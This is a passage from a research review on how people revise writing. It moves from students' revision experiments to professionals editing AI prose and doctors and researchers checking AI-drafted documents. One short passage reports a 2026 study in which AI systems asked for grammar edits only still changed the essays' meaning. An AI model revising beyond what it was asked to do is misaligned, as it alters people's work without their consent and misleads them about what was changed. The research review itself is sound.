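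In a second experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave the same task to basic writers, whom they identified by low verbal scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. The prompt did not improve these writers' revisions. The researchers concluded that it may help entry-level students but is not effective for basic writers.

The two results make sense together if good global revision requires both skill and a task definition that includes it:

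| Can the student find and fix global problems? | Does the student already think revising includes them? | Likely effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Better revisions |
| Yes | Yes | Little change |
| No | No | More attempts, perhaps, but little improvement |
| No | Yes | Little change |

On this reading, many of the entry-level students belong in the first row, and the basic writers in the third or fourth. Professional editors, in the second row, might also gain nothing from the prompt, though for the opposite reason. So if the prompt doesn't help a reviser, that alone doesn't show what the reviser lacks.

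It would help to know whether the basic writers attempted more global changes. If they moved and cut more material but their letters got no better, the prompt changed their idea of revision, but they lacked the skill to revise that way. If they kept correcting sentences, the prompt may not have changed their idea of revision, and the experiment would provide little evidence about their skill.

Like the schoolchildren with cards, basic writers who understood the prompt could still fail at any later step. One who moved the engineering to the top, for example, might still write an opening so full of grammatical errors that the judges gave the letter no credit for its better structure. Writers with low verbal scores may also have trouble following the instruction itself. Researchers could give basic writers the diagnosis ("Your reason for applying comes too late") and see whether they can repair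 the letter. If they can, the missing skill would be finding the problem.

The difference between the two experiments could also be smaller than it looks. Suppose each compared two groups of 20 students, and the prompt raised the entry-level students' scores by 0.7 of a standard deviation and the basic writers' by 0.4. Only the first increase would be statistically significant by the ordinary test, but the difference of 0.3 between the increases could easily be due to chance. To show that the prompt works better for one population than for the other, researchers have to compare the two effects directly.

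### What else the eight minutes may have changed

In 1991 Wallace and Hayes set out to study task definition, a student's idea of what revision involves. But instruction on how to revise globally may also teach a procedure, such as reading to the end before changing anything. That procedure could help even students who already believed that revision includes structure. RayS wonders what would happen if teachers just told students to read their whole drafts first, a narrower proposal than teaching them to revise globally.

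The instructed students may also have tried harder. Students can infer from eight minutes of a researcher's attention that the exercise matters. If they are told only to "make it better", they have little idea how much work the researcher expects, and a student who wants to finish quickly can correct a few commas and claim to have complied. After hearing about global revision, the same student knows that this isn't enough. If so, the instruction worked by raising the standard for finishing rather than by teaching students about a part of revision they had never considered.

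An experiment with four groups could separate these possibilities:

| What students receive before revising | What it would test |
|---|---|
| "Make the text better" | How they revise without help |
| One sentence saying that they may reorganise, cut or add anything | Whether a wider task definition is enough |
| Eight minutes on how to revise globally | Whether they also need a procedure |
| Eight minutes on correcting sentences | Whether attention from a researcher is enough |

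If one sentence of instruction worked as well as eight minutes, task definition would be a convincing explanation. If only the eight minutes worked, students would seem to need some idea of how to revise globally as well as permission to do it.

The test should include a text that is already well organised. Students who have just heard about global revision may look for something to move whether or not anything is in the wrong place. This habit earns credit on a text with a serious structural fault but could damage a sound one, and a study that uses only faulty texts would not detect that damage.

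### Errors that people can correct but do not find

Psychologists have asked a similar question about smaller errors. A student who leaves "The engineers needs a key" in a notice may not know the rule for subject-verb agreement, or may know it and fail to apply it. *Error-Correction in Text* (Plumb et al., 1994) calls the first explanation a knowledge deficit and the second a processing deficit. Plumb and colleagues planted errors in two texts and compared the number and types of errors that high-school and college students corrected under three conditions.

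In both age groups, failure to detect the errors was a bigger obstacle than not knowing how to correct them. Plumb and colleagues suggested that the students might have had few strategies for finding errors, might not have cared enough to search, or might have misunderstood the task. Only the last is a problem of task definition, so evidence of a processing deficit does not necessarily show that students define revision too narrowly.

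Hacker and colleagues (1994), in *Text Revision*, measured detection and knowledge in separate sessions. People first tried to find spelling, grammatical and meaning errors in a text. In the next session they tried to correct the same errors in exercises like those in a workbook. The researchers could then classify each error by both results:

| | Corrects the error in the exercise | Does not correct it in the exercise |
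|---|---|---|
| **Finds it in the text** | Has the knowledge and used it | Noticed a fault without knowing the remedy |
| **Misses it in the text** | Processing deficit | Knowledge deficit |

Suppose a student finds 8 of the 20 errors in a text and later corrects 14 of the 20 in the exercises, including the 8 already found. Of the 12 errors the student missed, the student could correct 6 but not the other 6. Practice in searching might help with the first 6, but the student would need lessons in grammar or vocabulary for the rest. The score of 8 out of 20 from the first session would not distinguish between these two kinds of missed error.

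Hacker and colleagues found that people seldom detected grammatical or meaning errors they could not correct, and missed some that they could. For spelling errors, knowing the correction may have been enough for detection. Someone who can spell "receive" will usually notice "recieve", but someone who knows that hot water can't be both on and off may still miss the contradiction between sentences 3 and 5.

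The exercises may overstate the knowledge people could have used while reading. Someone using a workbook normally knows that something needs correcting, and often which sentence it is in. A student who knows that "The engineers needs a key" contains an error can try changing each of its five words in turn. To find the same error in a page of mostly correct sentences, the student must first suspect that sentence.

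In Hacker and colleagues' second experiment, one group answered questions about the text's content, another answered questions about its surface features, and a third answered none. Both groups that answered questions detected nearly twice as many meaning errors as the third. The questions did not affect how many spelling or grammatical errors people detected.

A narrow task definition does not explain this result well, since everyone was already trying to find meaning errors. The questions may have made people read more thoroughly or connect one part of the text with another. Oddly, questions about the surface also helped people find meaning errors, but not surface errors. Perhaps any question makes readers go back through the text, and rereading helps them notice conflicting statements more than wrong verb endings.

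Searching for faults also takes effort. Becker describes an experiment in which the psychologist Annie Piolat and her colleagues gave psychology undergraduates versions of a magazine article with added errors of spelling, syntax or coherence. Reading to find problems placed much more demand on working memory than reading for basic understanding. People may therefore slip back into ordinary reading to save work.

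The finding that people must know a correction before they can detect an error does not fully apply to global problems. Kobayashi and Rinnert cite research in which people writing in a second language could identify weaknesses in their texts without being able to propose solutions. They also cite a 1982 study by Elsa Bartlett in which skilled and less skilled writers detected more problems, such as ambiguous references, than they corrected. Noticing a wrong verb ending is nearly the same as knowing the right one, but a reader can get lost in a badly organised essay without having any idea of a better order.

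A workbook exercise for global problems would also be difficult to design. A researcher could ask students who had left the key in sentence 6, "What should tenants read first?" Most would probably answer correctly, but they would have learned the diagnosis from the question, which reveals that the readers are tenants and that the order is wrong. A correct answer would show that students could apply a remedy, but not that they could have found the problem by looking harder.

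### Longer teaching and later studies

Eight minutes of instruction would appeal to teachers with little time. Isaacs, in *Process Writing Instruction in Practice*, describes evidence that teachers in schools and colleges doubt the value of making time for peer review, drafts and guided rewriting. Younger pupils seem to need more than an opportunity to revise. López notes that when researchers ask novices to revise without further instruction, they tend to make superficial changes that do little for the text. Becker summarises a study by Lucile Chanquoy in which third and fifth graders made more revisions when they waited until they had finished writing, but most were still surface corrections.

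Several studies reviewed by Kobayashi and Rinnert had results similar to those of the eight-minute experiments. In 1988 Duane Roen and R. J. Willey found that a few questions about the audience improved students' revisions. Later research with second-language students found that explicit teaching of global and local strategies helped them revise both their own essays and other people's. In another study, second-language students came to see revision as more than correcting errors and gave more thought to the reader.

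Kobayashi and Rinnert's own experiment gives some evidence of how much of this is skill. They gave 53 Japanese university students English texts with 12 planted coherence problems. Five concerned links between sentences, four concerned paragraph structure, and three concerned the whole essay, such as an introduction that did not match the conclusion. Twenty-two undergraduates had taken two semesters of English writing classes, in which they revised several drafts after comments from teachers or classmates. Another 19 undergraduates had taken no such classes, and the remaining 12 participants were graduate students.

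The taught undergraduates averaged 27.14 on a 43-item English test, slightly below the untaught undergraduates' 28.50 and well below the graduates' 35.67. Yet they did better than the untaught group on essay-level problems and came close to the graduates. The graduates' main advantage was on problems with the links between sentences, where proficiency in English mattered most.

All the students had some help defining the task, because the researchers told them that most errors of grammar and vocabulary were already gone and asked them to consider the relation and unity among sentences. The untaught students still did worse on the essay as a whole, so the classes probably gave the taught students some knowledge of how English essays work as well as a broader idea of revision. However, "unity among sentences" is not the same as the plan of an essay, and some students may have understood it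 narrowly. The taught students were also about a year older, and the researchers did not assign students to the classes at random.

In *What Triggers Revision?* (Hayes, 2004), published eight years after the experiments with application letters, Hayes still called for more research on how to teach students to recognise and apply standards of quality while they write. Becker adds that Hayes thought many traditional methods, including teachers' comments on drafts and model texts, failed to help novices revise.

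No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the eight-minute experiment directly, so the evidence for such brief instruction still comes mainly from the 1990s. A new experiment would be inexpensive. Researchers could also bring the students back a week later and give them another text with no reminder, to see whether they still read to the end before correcting the first sentence.

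## Professional writers edit paragraphs written by AI

The students in the eight-minute experiments and the people who revised the coach's letter worked on texts by human writers. AI systems usually produce fluent, grammatical prose whatever the quality of its content, so a reviser who thinks of the job as proofreading may find little to do. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) studied what professional writers would change in AI prose. They first posted the study in 2024, and its AI models are long out of date, but researchers still train and test systems on its data.

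Eighteen writers edited 1,057 AI-written paragraphs and made 8,035 edits, about 7.6 per paragraph. The writers all had a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree in writing or were studying for one. The researchers called the collection LAMP, for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished".

To get realistic assignments, the researchers collected published paragraphs, 815 of them from fiction in *The New Yorker* and the rest from an advice column and the travel, food and personal writing in *The New York Times*. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into an instruction, such as "What does Becky do when she finds herself too keyed up to be hungry?" GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 70B wrote a new paragraph from each instruction, and the new paragraphs averaged 205 words. The professional writers who edited them did not know which model had written each one. They could highlight any stretch of text,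 or span, then rewrite or delete it and assign the fault to one of seven categories.

### Seven categories of fault

The categories came from an earlier round in which eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described each fault in their own words. Two of the researchers separately grouped the resulting 50 labels, then discussed them until they agreed on a list. They kept a category only if it covered labels from at least four of the writers.

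| Category | Share of edits | What a reviser has to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28 percent | A word or phrase |
| Poor sentence structure | 20 percent | A sentence, or the link between two |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18 percent | A phrase or sentence, and what the reader can already infer |
| Cliché | 17 percent | A phrase |
| Purple prose (overly ornate writing) | 17 percent together with the next two | A phrase or sentence |
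| Lack of specificity and detail | See above | A passage, and what the reader would want to picture |
| Tense inconsistency | See above | The verbs in neighbouring sentences |

Awkward wording, poor sentence structure and clichés are mostly local problems, and they account for 65 percent of the edits. Unnecessary exposition and missing detail depend more on the reader's needs, but a writer can usually fix them within a sentence or two. No category covers a weak argument, a badly ordered document or writing for the wrong audience.

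In the main study, the writers could also choose "Other", but they did so for only 10 of 8,035 edits. Chakrabarty and colleagues took this as evidence that the list was complete. But the writers had learned the categories beforehand and, like the students with cards, may have settled for the nearest one. When the researchers grouped the original labels into categories, they also lost some information about whether a problem was in a sentence or a larger part of the text. They put the label "Structure" under poor *sentence* structure, and "Creating a scene" under lack of detail.

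The writers replaced text in 74 percent of their edits, deleted it in 18 percent, and inserted it in 8 percent. Software that compares meanings rated 70 percent of the replacements and insertions as preserving the meaning, much like Faigley and Witte's surface changes, though the researchers chose the cutoff for this rating by hand and acknowledge that it is fuzzy. Some of the other edits changed the story. In one paragraph, the writer replaced vague "unsaid words" between the characters with a secret the woman had kept from the others, that her boyfriend was black.

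Some of the local faults are noticeable only to someone who reads many AI paragraphs. An editor who saw "unspoken" in a single paragraph would have no reason to cut it, but the word appeared in about 15 percent of the AI paragraphs. All three models also overused phrases such as "sense of" and "weight of", which were rare in the published originals. A writer who edited 123 paragraphs emailed the researchers to say that the models often put "seem to" before verbs that would be stronger without it.

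### Agreeing where the fault is

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the others averaged 6.0 and 6.3. On average, 57 percent of what one writer marked overlapped with what another marked, and 23 percent both overlapped and had the same category. So when two writers marked the same text, they chose the same category roughly 40 percent of the time. If they had chosen categories at random, in the proportions shown in the table, they would have agreed about 20 percent of the time.

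In the terms of the earlier experiments, these professionals agreed fairly well in detecting faults and much less well in diagnosing them. All three objected to a comparison between some numbers and "an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and replaced it, while the third called it unnecessary and deleted it. Each writer's remedy fit the diagnosis, as the 1987 model of revision would predict. But a phrase can be both trite and unnecessary, so writers who chose different labels may still have seen the same fault.

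The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. One writer's median score for the unedited paragraphs was 7 and another's was 2, so the researchers adjusted for how strict each writer was. The writers made about 10 edits to paragraphs with an adjusted score of 2 and about 2 edits to those with an adjusted score of 10. Higher-scoring paragraphs had fewer clichés and awkward phrases, but they needed about as many edits for unnecessary exposition and missing detail as lower-scoring ones.

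### Detecting a span and rewriting it

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested whether AI could do the editing. They tested how well it found faulty spans separately from how well it rewrote them, citing work by Scardamalia and by Hayes and his colleagues.

To test detection, researchers gave the AI systems up to 25 examples of the writers' markings and had them mark and categorise faulty spans in new paragraphs. The best systems scored 46 percent for overlap with a writer's markings, compared with 57 percent between writers. When the category also had to match, the best score was 21 percent, compared with 23 percent between writers. The systems came close to the writers partly because the writers often disagreed with one another.

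These scores measure how much of what the AI marked was also marked by a writer. They do not show how much the AI missed, so a system that marked one obvious cliché in a paragraph with eight faults could score 100 percent. They therefore cannot be compared with the experts' detection rate for the coach's letter.

For rewriting, the researchers wrote a separate prompt for each category, with 25 examples of how writers had fixed that kind of fault. This resembles the means-ends table in the 1987 model, because the diagnosis determines which remedies the AI sees. The AI did well at simplifying purple prose and at cutting explanations from the ends of sentences. It did badly when a passage needed new detail, as with this span from a piece of travel writing:

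- **Original:** "He tips generously but modestly, as if acknowledging a pact of respect"
- **Writer's edit:** "Then he hands his card, always leaving a 22% tip"
- **AI's edit:** "He tips generously yet with restraint, honoring a mutual respect"

The study lists this fault under poor sentence structure. The AI's edit changes the sentence but keeps the vague idea. The writer replaced that idea with a fact about how the man tips, which suggests the label did not fully describe the problem the writer had noticed.

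Twelve of the writers then ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs that they had not seen before, without knowing who had edited what. Three writers judged each set, giving 600 rankings. For half the paragraphs, the AI found the faulty spans itself, and for the other half it rewrote spans that a writer had marked. These are the average ranks, with 1 the best:

| Version | AI found the spans | Writer found the spans |
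|---|---|---|
| Edited by a writer | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| Edited by AI | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Unedited | 2.55 | 2.47 |

The writer's version ranked first 65 percent of the time, and the unedited version ranked last 60 percent of the time. The AI's edits ranked no better when a writer, rather than the AI, had found the faults, so Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that rewriting, not detection, held the AI back.

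The ranks support this only weakly. A version that always comes second has an average rank of 2, whether it is nearly as good as the writer's or barely better than the original. So better detection could have improved the AI's edits without changing their rank. The two halves of the test also used different paragraphs. But when the AI and the writer worked on the same spans, the judges usually preferred the writer's version, so the AI's rewriting was clearly weaker.

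AI systems may also revise more than their instructions call for. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems essays that people had written in 2021, along with expert feedback, and asked for grammar edits only. The systems still significantly changed the essays' meaning.

### What the edits show about expert attention

The professional writers in LAMP had little opportunity to find problems larger than phrasing, so the shares of edits don't show that such writers care mainly about phrasing, which would contradict Sommers. Each paragraph stood alone, and the researchers had chosen published originals that made sense without context. An editor who received only sentence 2 of the tenants' notice could correct "recieve" but could not know that the request for a key came too late. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that editing paragraphs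 may miss structural or thematic problems that appear only in longer texts.

The method also favoured small repairs. The researchers defined edits as changes to phrases, clauses or sentences, and the writers worked by highlighting spans. A writer who wanted to move the last sentence to the beginning had to delete it and reinsert it there, which would count as two edits.

A small edit can have a large purpose, as when Sommers's experienced writer swapped public examples for private ones to suit the audience. LAMP does not record such purposes. A follow-up paper, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), notes that the original study did not collect the writers' reasons. The original study also included no novices, so it cannot show whether a less experienced reader would have marked the same spans.

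In LAMP, trained writers found about one fault every 27 words of fluent prose. Many of their changes went beyond correctness, since sentences like the one about tipping break no rule of grammar.

Counting edits by reason would give different results. In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), researchers analysed the changes that clinicians made to AI-drafted medical notes and counted all changes made for the same reason as one edit, even if they were in different places. By that method, the caretaker who rearranged the notice for the tenants made one edit, while counting spans would give several deletions and a move. The method depends on working out the reason correctly, which is difficult if the reviser has not explained it.

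### Editors who also check facts

*Beemo*, another 2024 collection, by Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, covers more kinds of writing: summaries, rewritten texts, answers to questions, and pieces such as poems. Twenty-five experienced editors, supervised by two lead editors, corrected 2,187 responses from ten openly available AI models. The models, which included versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, were small or old even then.

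The editors had no list of categories. Their instructions were to judge whether the response suited the request, check facts where necessary, and improve style and coherence. Fourteen of them later described the most common faults in a survey:

- inconsistent formatting, such as a list that is only partly in order
- factual errors and invented information
- weak creative writing, especially poems
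- complicated, repetitive vocabulary and too much explanation
- repetitive structure and a lack of natural flow

The last two resemble faults in LAMP, although the editors, models and kinds of text were different. Factual errors appear only in Beemo, probably because its editors had to check facts, while LAMP's writers mostly edited fiction. The survey does not include counts, so it cannot show which faults were most common.

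Beemo also leaves out some of the worst global problems. Editors could skip a response that did not follow the request closely or needed major improvement, and the researchers discarded the skipped responses. Answering the wrong question is a serious global fault however well the response reads, but many responses with this fault never entered the collection.

The researchers recommended changing 20 to 40 percent of each response, but the editors changed 70 percent on average. The editors said the limit was hard to keep to and that rewriting whole sections could work better than repairing parts, especially in summaries and open-ended writing. This fits Flower and her colleagues' rule of density. LAMP's writers could also rewrite long spans, but they had to classify each span as a single kind of fault, which may have discouraged long rewrites.

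### Learning from expert edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues used LAMP, which had grown to 1,282 paragraphs, to train a system that scores writing. Each paragraph had an unedited and an edited version, and they trained the system to score the edited version higher. They then tested it on 4,729 pairs of texts for which people had already chosen the better one. The system chose the same text 74 percent of the time. GPT-4o, with no special training, did so only 41 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, largely because it tended to choose AI-written text over human writing.

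In a further test, an AI editor produced 20 revisions of each draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen revision and the revision the system had scored highest, from best (1) to worst (3). The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58. Editing alone helped only a little, but choosing among the edits helped much more. The AI could apparently edit well some of the time but needed a better way to identify its good revisions. This qualifies the earlier conclusion about rewriting, since part of the difficulty may have been in evaluating the new text.

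"Slop" is a popular term for low-quality writing that seems to come from AI. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what the term meant. From their answers, the researchers listed seven kinds of fault: low information density, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, repetitive structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone.

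Three professional copy-editors then marked these faults in short answers and in news articles averaging 871 words, some of them by human writers. The faults most strongly linked to judging a text "slop" were irrelevance, low density and tone. Irrelevance and low density concern what a text does for its reader, which LAMP's categories barely cover. The longer texts may have made such faults easier to see, but the editors were also instructed in a guide to look for irrelevance.

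The copy-editors agreed well on which passages were faulty, with overlaps of 64 to 80 percent, but their agreement on whether a whole text was slop was close to chance. GPT-5, given the same guide, found only about a tenth of the text the editors highlighted.

### What expert and lay readers prefer

A later experiment did compare trained writers with lay readers. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from MFA programmes, and three AI models imitate well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The same writers and 131 lay readers then compared pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. By majority vote, the writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7 percent of pairs, and the lay readers in 44 percent.

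The lay readers mostly praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. The experts more often discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives and how an image supported the theme, and they quoted the text more. One lay reader complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. Someone who knows what the writer was trying to do may think the same sentences succeed. Trained writers have more practice explaining their preferences, so the two groups may differ less in how they read than in how they explain their preferences.

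The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, and the experts' preference reversed. They chose the AI excerpt in 62 percent of pairs, and the lay readers chose it in 69 percent. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a companion analysis with 516 general readers, reports that the extra training removed stylistic habits such as frequent clichés. It also largely eliminated the experts' tendency to reject the excerpts that AI-detection software identified most easily.

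The reversal suggests that much of what the experts had objected to was style. However, the human and AI writers were all given a detailed description of each excerpt's content. None of them had to decide what should happen or what to leave out, so the judges had little chance to fault those decisions. The experiment does not show whether experts would prefer a whole novel by the same system.

### Newer models and longer stories

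The style of AI prose has changed since LAMP. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports that a detector that relies on prose style caught 98.8 percent of stories by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 41.2 percent of those by Claude Opus 5 and 17.2 percent of those by Claude Fable 5.1. A commercial detector still caught more than 99 percent of all three models' stories, so their prose remains recognisable, but professionals who edited it might well produce different categories from LAMP's.

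AI systems have also become much better at recognising AI prose. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), GPT-4o correctly identified a text's prose as human or AI 55 percent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94 percent of the time. This progress is a reason not to treat GPT-4o's 2024 performance as a lasting limit, although recognising who wrote a text differs from finding its faults.

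Longer stories contain patterns that LAMP could not capture. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 human stories with stories that five newer models wrote from the same premises. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words, and the researchers used AI to record 304 features of each, such as how far it departs from chronological order. The AI stories tended to explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices. A program using only features of the narrative, and none of style, could separate human from AI stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100.

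The researchers also edited AI stories for style, as in LAMP, and the program still scored 93.9. The phrase-level edits left the narrative patterns largely intact. In Beemo, by contrast, expert editing made AI text much harder for a style-based detector to identify. An editor can therefore make a story sound less like AI without changing how its plot works.

These patterns are not necessarily faults, since a children's magazine may want a story told in order with a clear moral. But over-explanation bothered LAMP's writers in individual sentences, and here it appears across whole stories. *CraftAlign* (2026) describes a system that suggests changes across a story, such as when to reveal information and how to end, instead of repairing separate phrases. In a human study, its suggestions led to better revisions than other automatic methods did.

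## People check whole documents written by AI

The professional writers who edited AI paragraphs had little chance to find faults in whole documents, but people who use AI at work often receive a complete draft and have to decide whether to send it. The best test of this kind of checking with planted errors is a medical simulation published in 2025. Researchers at MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the replies had significant errors. According to *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, an article in the trade magazine Medical Economics, at least 65 percent of the doctors missed each error, and between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty replies without any edits. One doctor corrected all four errors.

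### Errors in replies to patients

| Error in the reply | Level | What a doctor had to do to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a drug | Local | Read the word closely |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Local | Compare a statement with current guidance |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Global | Compare the whole reply with the patient's symptoms |
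| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug | Global | Compare the whole reply with the child's symptoms |

The last two errors are global, even though the replies were short. One reply gave general information about stomach viruses to a parent whose child needed urgent care, and rewording a sentence would not have fixed it.

Only five doctors noticed the diabetic emergency, and at most seven noticed each of the other three errors. That is at most 26 of 80 possible detections, or about a third. Medical Economics does not give exact rates for the other three, so it is unclear whether the doctors were better at finding local or global errors. But at least 13 doctors missed the typo, which is hard to explain if fluent prose makes only global errors harder to notice.

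Some doctors edited a faulty reply and still left the error in it. At least 13 doctors missed each error, but no more than 9 sent the reply unedited, so at least 4 must have changed something else. For the diabetic emergency, at least 6 did. They may have improved the tone without noticing that the advice was about the wrong illness, much as a novice might correct a misspelling in a notice without noticing that it was written for the wrong reader.

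Primary care doctors presumably know the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, so most of those who missed it probably didn't apply what they knew. The outdated vaccine advice is a harder case to judge, because some doctors may not have known the current guidance.

The researchers suggested that doctors might have relied too much on the AI, assumed it agreed with them, been tired, or stopped considering other diagnoses after reading a plausible one. Fourteen of the 18 replies had no significant error, which may also have made the doctors less watchful. Afterwards, 90 percent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use.

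None of these explanations depends on smooth wording. To show that fluency was to blame, the researchers would have needed clumsily written replies with the same errors. They would also have needed human drafts to show that doctors check AI drafts less carefully than human ones. Experts miss problems in human writing too, and they missed 42 percent of those planted in the coach's letter.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave more than 1,300 teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and told some that a person had given the score and others that AI had. Teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they believed it came from AI, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Only the label differed, so the effect came from trust in AI rather than the quality of its prose,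 and trust could also explain some of the errors the doctors missed.

### Literature reviews that look competent

A literature review demands more of a reader than a reply to a patient, because its writer has to select, connect and judge many sources. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) compares several AI-assisted reviews of research on how food systems become more sustainable. For one of them, the researchers chose 31 papers, had Claude write a review of about 1,500 words, and then edited it. Claude's draft seemed competent at first, but on close reading they found faults in its content and structure.

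| Fault in the AI draft | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| It left out 11 of the 31 papers | Spent eight hours finding the gaps and working the papers in |
| It listed criticisms of the field's main theory without describing the theory | Added a description |
| It sometimes said what a paper was about without giving the findings | Added findings |
| It listed studies without connecting them | Added logical links and sentences that drew sections together |
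| It did not distinguish strong studies from weak ones | Added their own judgements |

Lahlou and colleagues judged most of the draft's points precise and informative, but the draft had no direct quotations or page references and few statistics. The edited version was more than twice as long. The assignment's word limit may have caused some of the vaguer statements, since 1,500 words leaves fewer than 50 for each of 31 papers. The researchers acknowledge that the limit may have been too tight.

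One passage contained no factual error but used its figures misleadingly. It said that nature conservation provided less than 10 percent of income for 81 percent of participating Dutch farms, and used this to question whether markets could make farming sustainable. The cited paper had used the same figures in arguing that subsidies were essential to keep farmers doing this work. Lahlou and colleagues had found that checking concrete details, such as sample sizes, was the most effective way to test AI summaries, but checking such details would not have exposed the problem here, because the figures were correct.

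Readers could detect other faults only by checking a second source. In an earlier review, based on the 31 papers it had rated most relevant, Claude wrote that future research should examine power and the Global South more closely. The researchers' own selection, which had only six papers in common with Claude's, showed that other scholars had already explored these subjects at length.

Lahlou also ran a small test on his own team. He knew of a relevant theory outside the mainstream, "arenas of development", and didn't mention it, to see whether the process would bring it up. It did not, although two of his colleagues had rated all 280 papers from which they chose the 31. So people working with AI can miss the same things it does.

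The four researchers knew the subject, knew which text was Claude's and were looking for its weaknesses. They write that the review could easily pass as scholarship to someone unfamiliar with the field, but they did not show it to any such readers. Because the study had no comparison group, we can't tell how much their expertise helped. Some of their edits also went beyond correcting faults. Lahlou, for example, introduced a new concept, the "transformation paradox".

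Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby (2026), in *LLMs for Academic Workflows*, had two specialists in educational AI score 20 reviews by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much older model, on 15 qualities, for a maximum of 75 points each. All 20 reviews scored between 52 and 61, which the researchers classed as "good" or "excellent". Yet the specialists found that the reviews repeated arguments, omitted key works, included irrelevant material and offered little synthesis. They also found local faults such as inconsistent tenses and formulaic transitions.

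One review, on ethics and bias in educational AI, scored 57 even though it cited nothing by two leading researchers on the subject and mentioned a paper about training AI to play the video game StarCraft. A total score can hide a serious global fault if the text does well on other qualities, just as a total detection rate can hide a reviewer's weakness. Chaudhry is affiliated with a company that makes AI research tools, though the paper openly reports the reviews' failings.

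### Noticing what is missing

Many of these faults were omissions, which specialists also find in other kinds of AI documents. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), experts examined AI drafts of documents for drug regulators. They found misread results, such as a claimed relationship between dose and response where none existed. The drafts also left out group sizes, doses and results from control groups. The experts found no "critical regulatory errors", but judged the drafts unsuitable for submission because of the omissions.

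In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' records, and their comments were mostly positive. The inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented information. These comments show only what the physicians noticed. The physicians may have missed many other omissions, or the summaries may have contained so many that even inattentive readers found some.

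*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, points out that omissions in clinical notes may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice that something is missing. *EduPanel* (2026) gives this some support from outside medicine. Experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 51 percent of the false positives, where a rating reports something that isn't there, and 40 percent of the false negatives, where it overlooks something that is. They also objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. AI systems can have trouble with omissions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no system caught were all deletions.

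Readers can find omissions more easily if they already know what a document should contain. Experts on drug regulation know that a report needs group sizes and can look for them. A literature review has no such standard contents, so its readers need to know the research itself. In Schriver's experiment, students who studied transcripts of confused readers became much better at noticing missing content, which suggests that people can learn some of this skill without becoming experts in a subject.

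Readers who lack that knowledge may concentrate on what they can check. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students complained mostly about invented citations and facts. The researchers suspect that students reported these errors more because they are easy to verify than because they are common. A student can look up a reference in a minute, but needs to know the field to notice that a review has left out the field's most important paper.

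### How students and researchers work with AI text

The best recent evidence on less experienced writers comes from *Exploring EFL Secondary Students' AI-generated Text Editing While Composition Writing* (Woo, Yu and Guo, 2025). The researchers recruited 29 students in Hong Kong, aged 12 to 18, who were learning English as a foreign language. The students recorded their screens while using chatbots to write a 500-word article. Twenty-five recordings showed a total of 266 edits involving AI text, which the researchers sorted into 15 types.

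The most common edits were inserting AI output (68), deleting AI text (58) and replacing it with the student's own words (44). One student in Hong Kong deleted the heading "Introduction", and another replaced "The Event" with "It". Only 2 students moved AI text, in 6 edits. Sommers's students rarely reordered anything either.

Woo and colleagues take the many insertions, deletions and replacements as a sign that students were actively evaluating the text. But they classified edits by operation and length, without recording what problem, if any, the student had noticed. The recordings averaged 24 minutes and ended with the workshop, so students may have made larger changes later. Most students built up their articles gradually, and only seven began by pasting in a whole article or a template for one. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well students can find global problems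 in a complete AI draft.

In *LogicTree* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), six graduate students and researchers from fields including medicine and economics discussed real examples of their work. They found AI useful for grammar, word choice and style in their own papers, but less useful for organising ideas and checking reasoning. Three of the six said AI revisions could sound fluent without being logically correct. One complained that AI could make a paragraph "sound perfect" but change its meaning or add claims the writer never intended.

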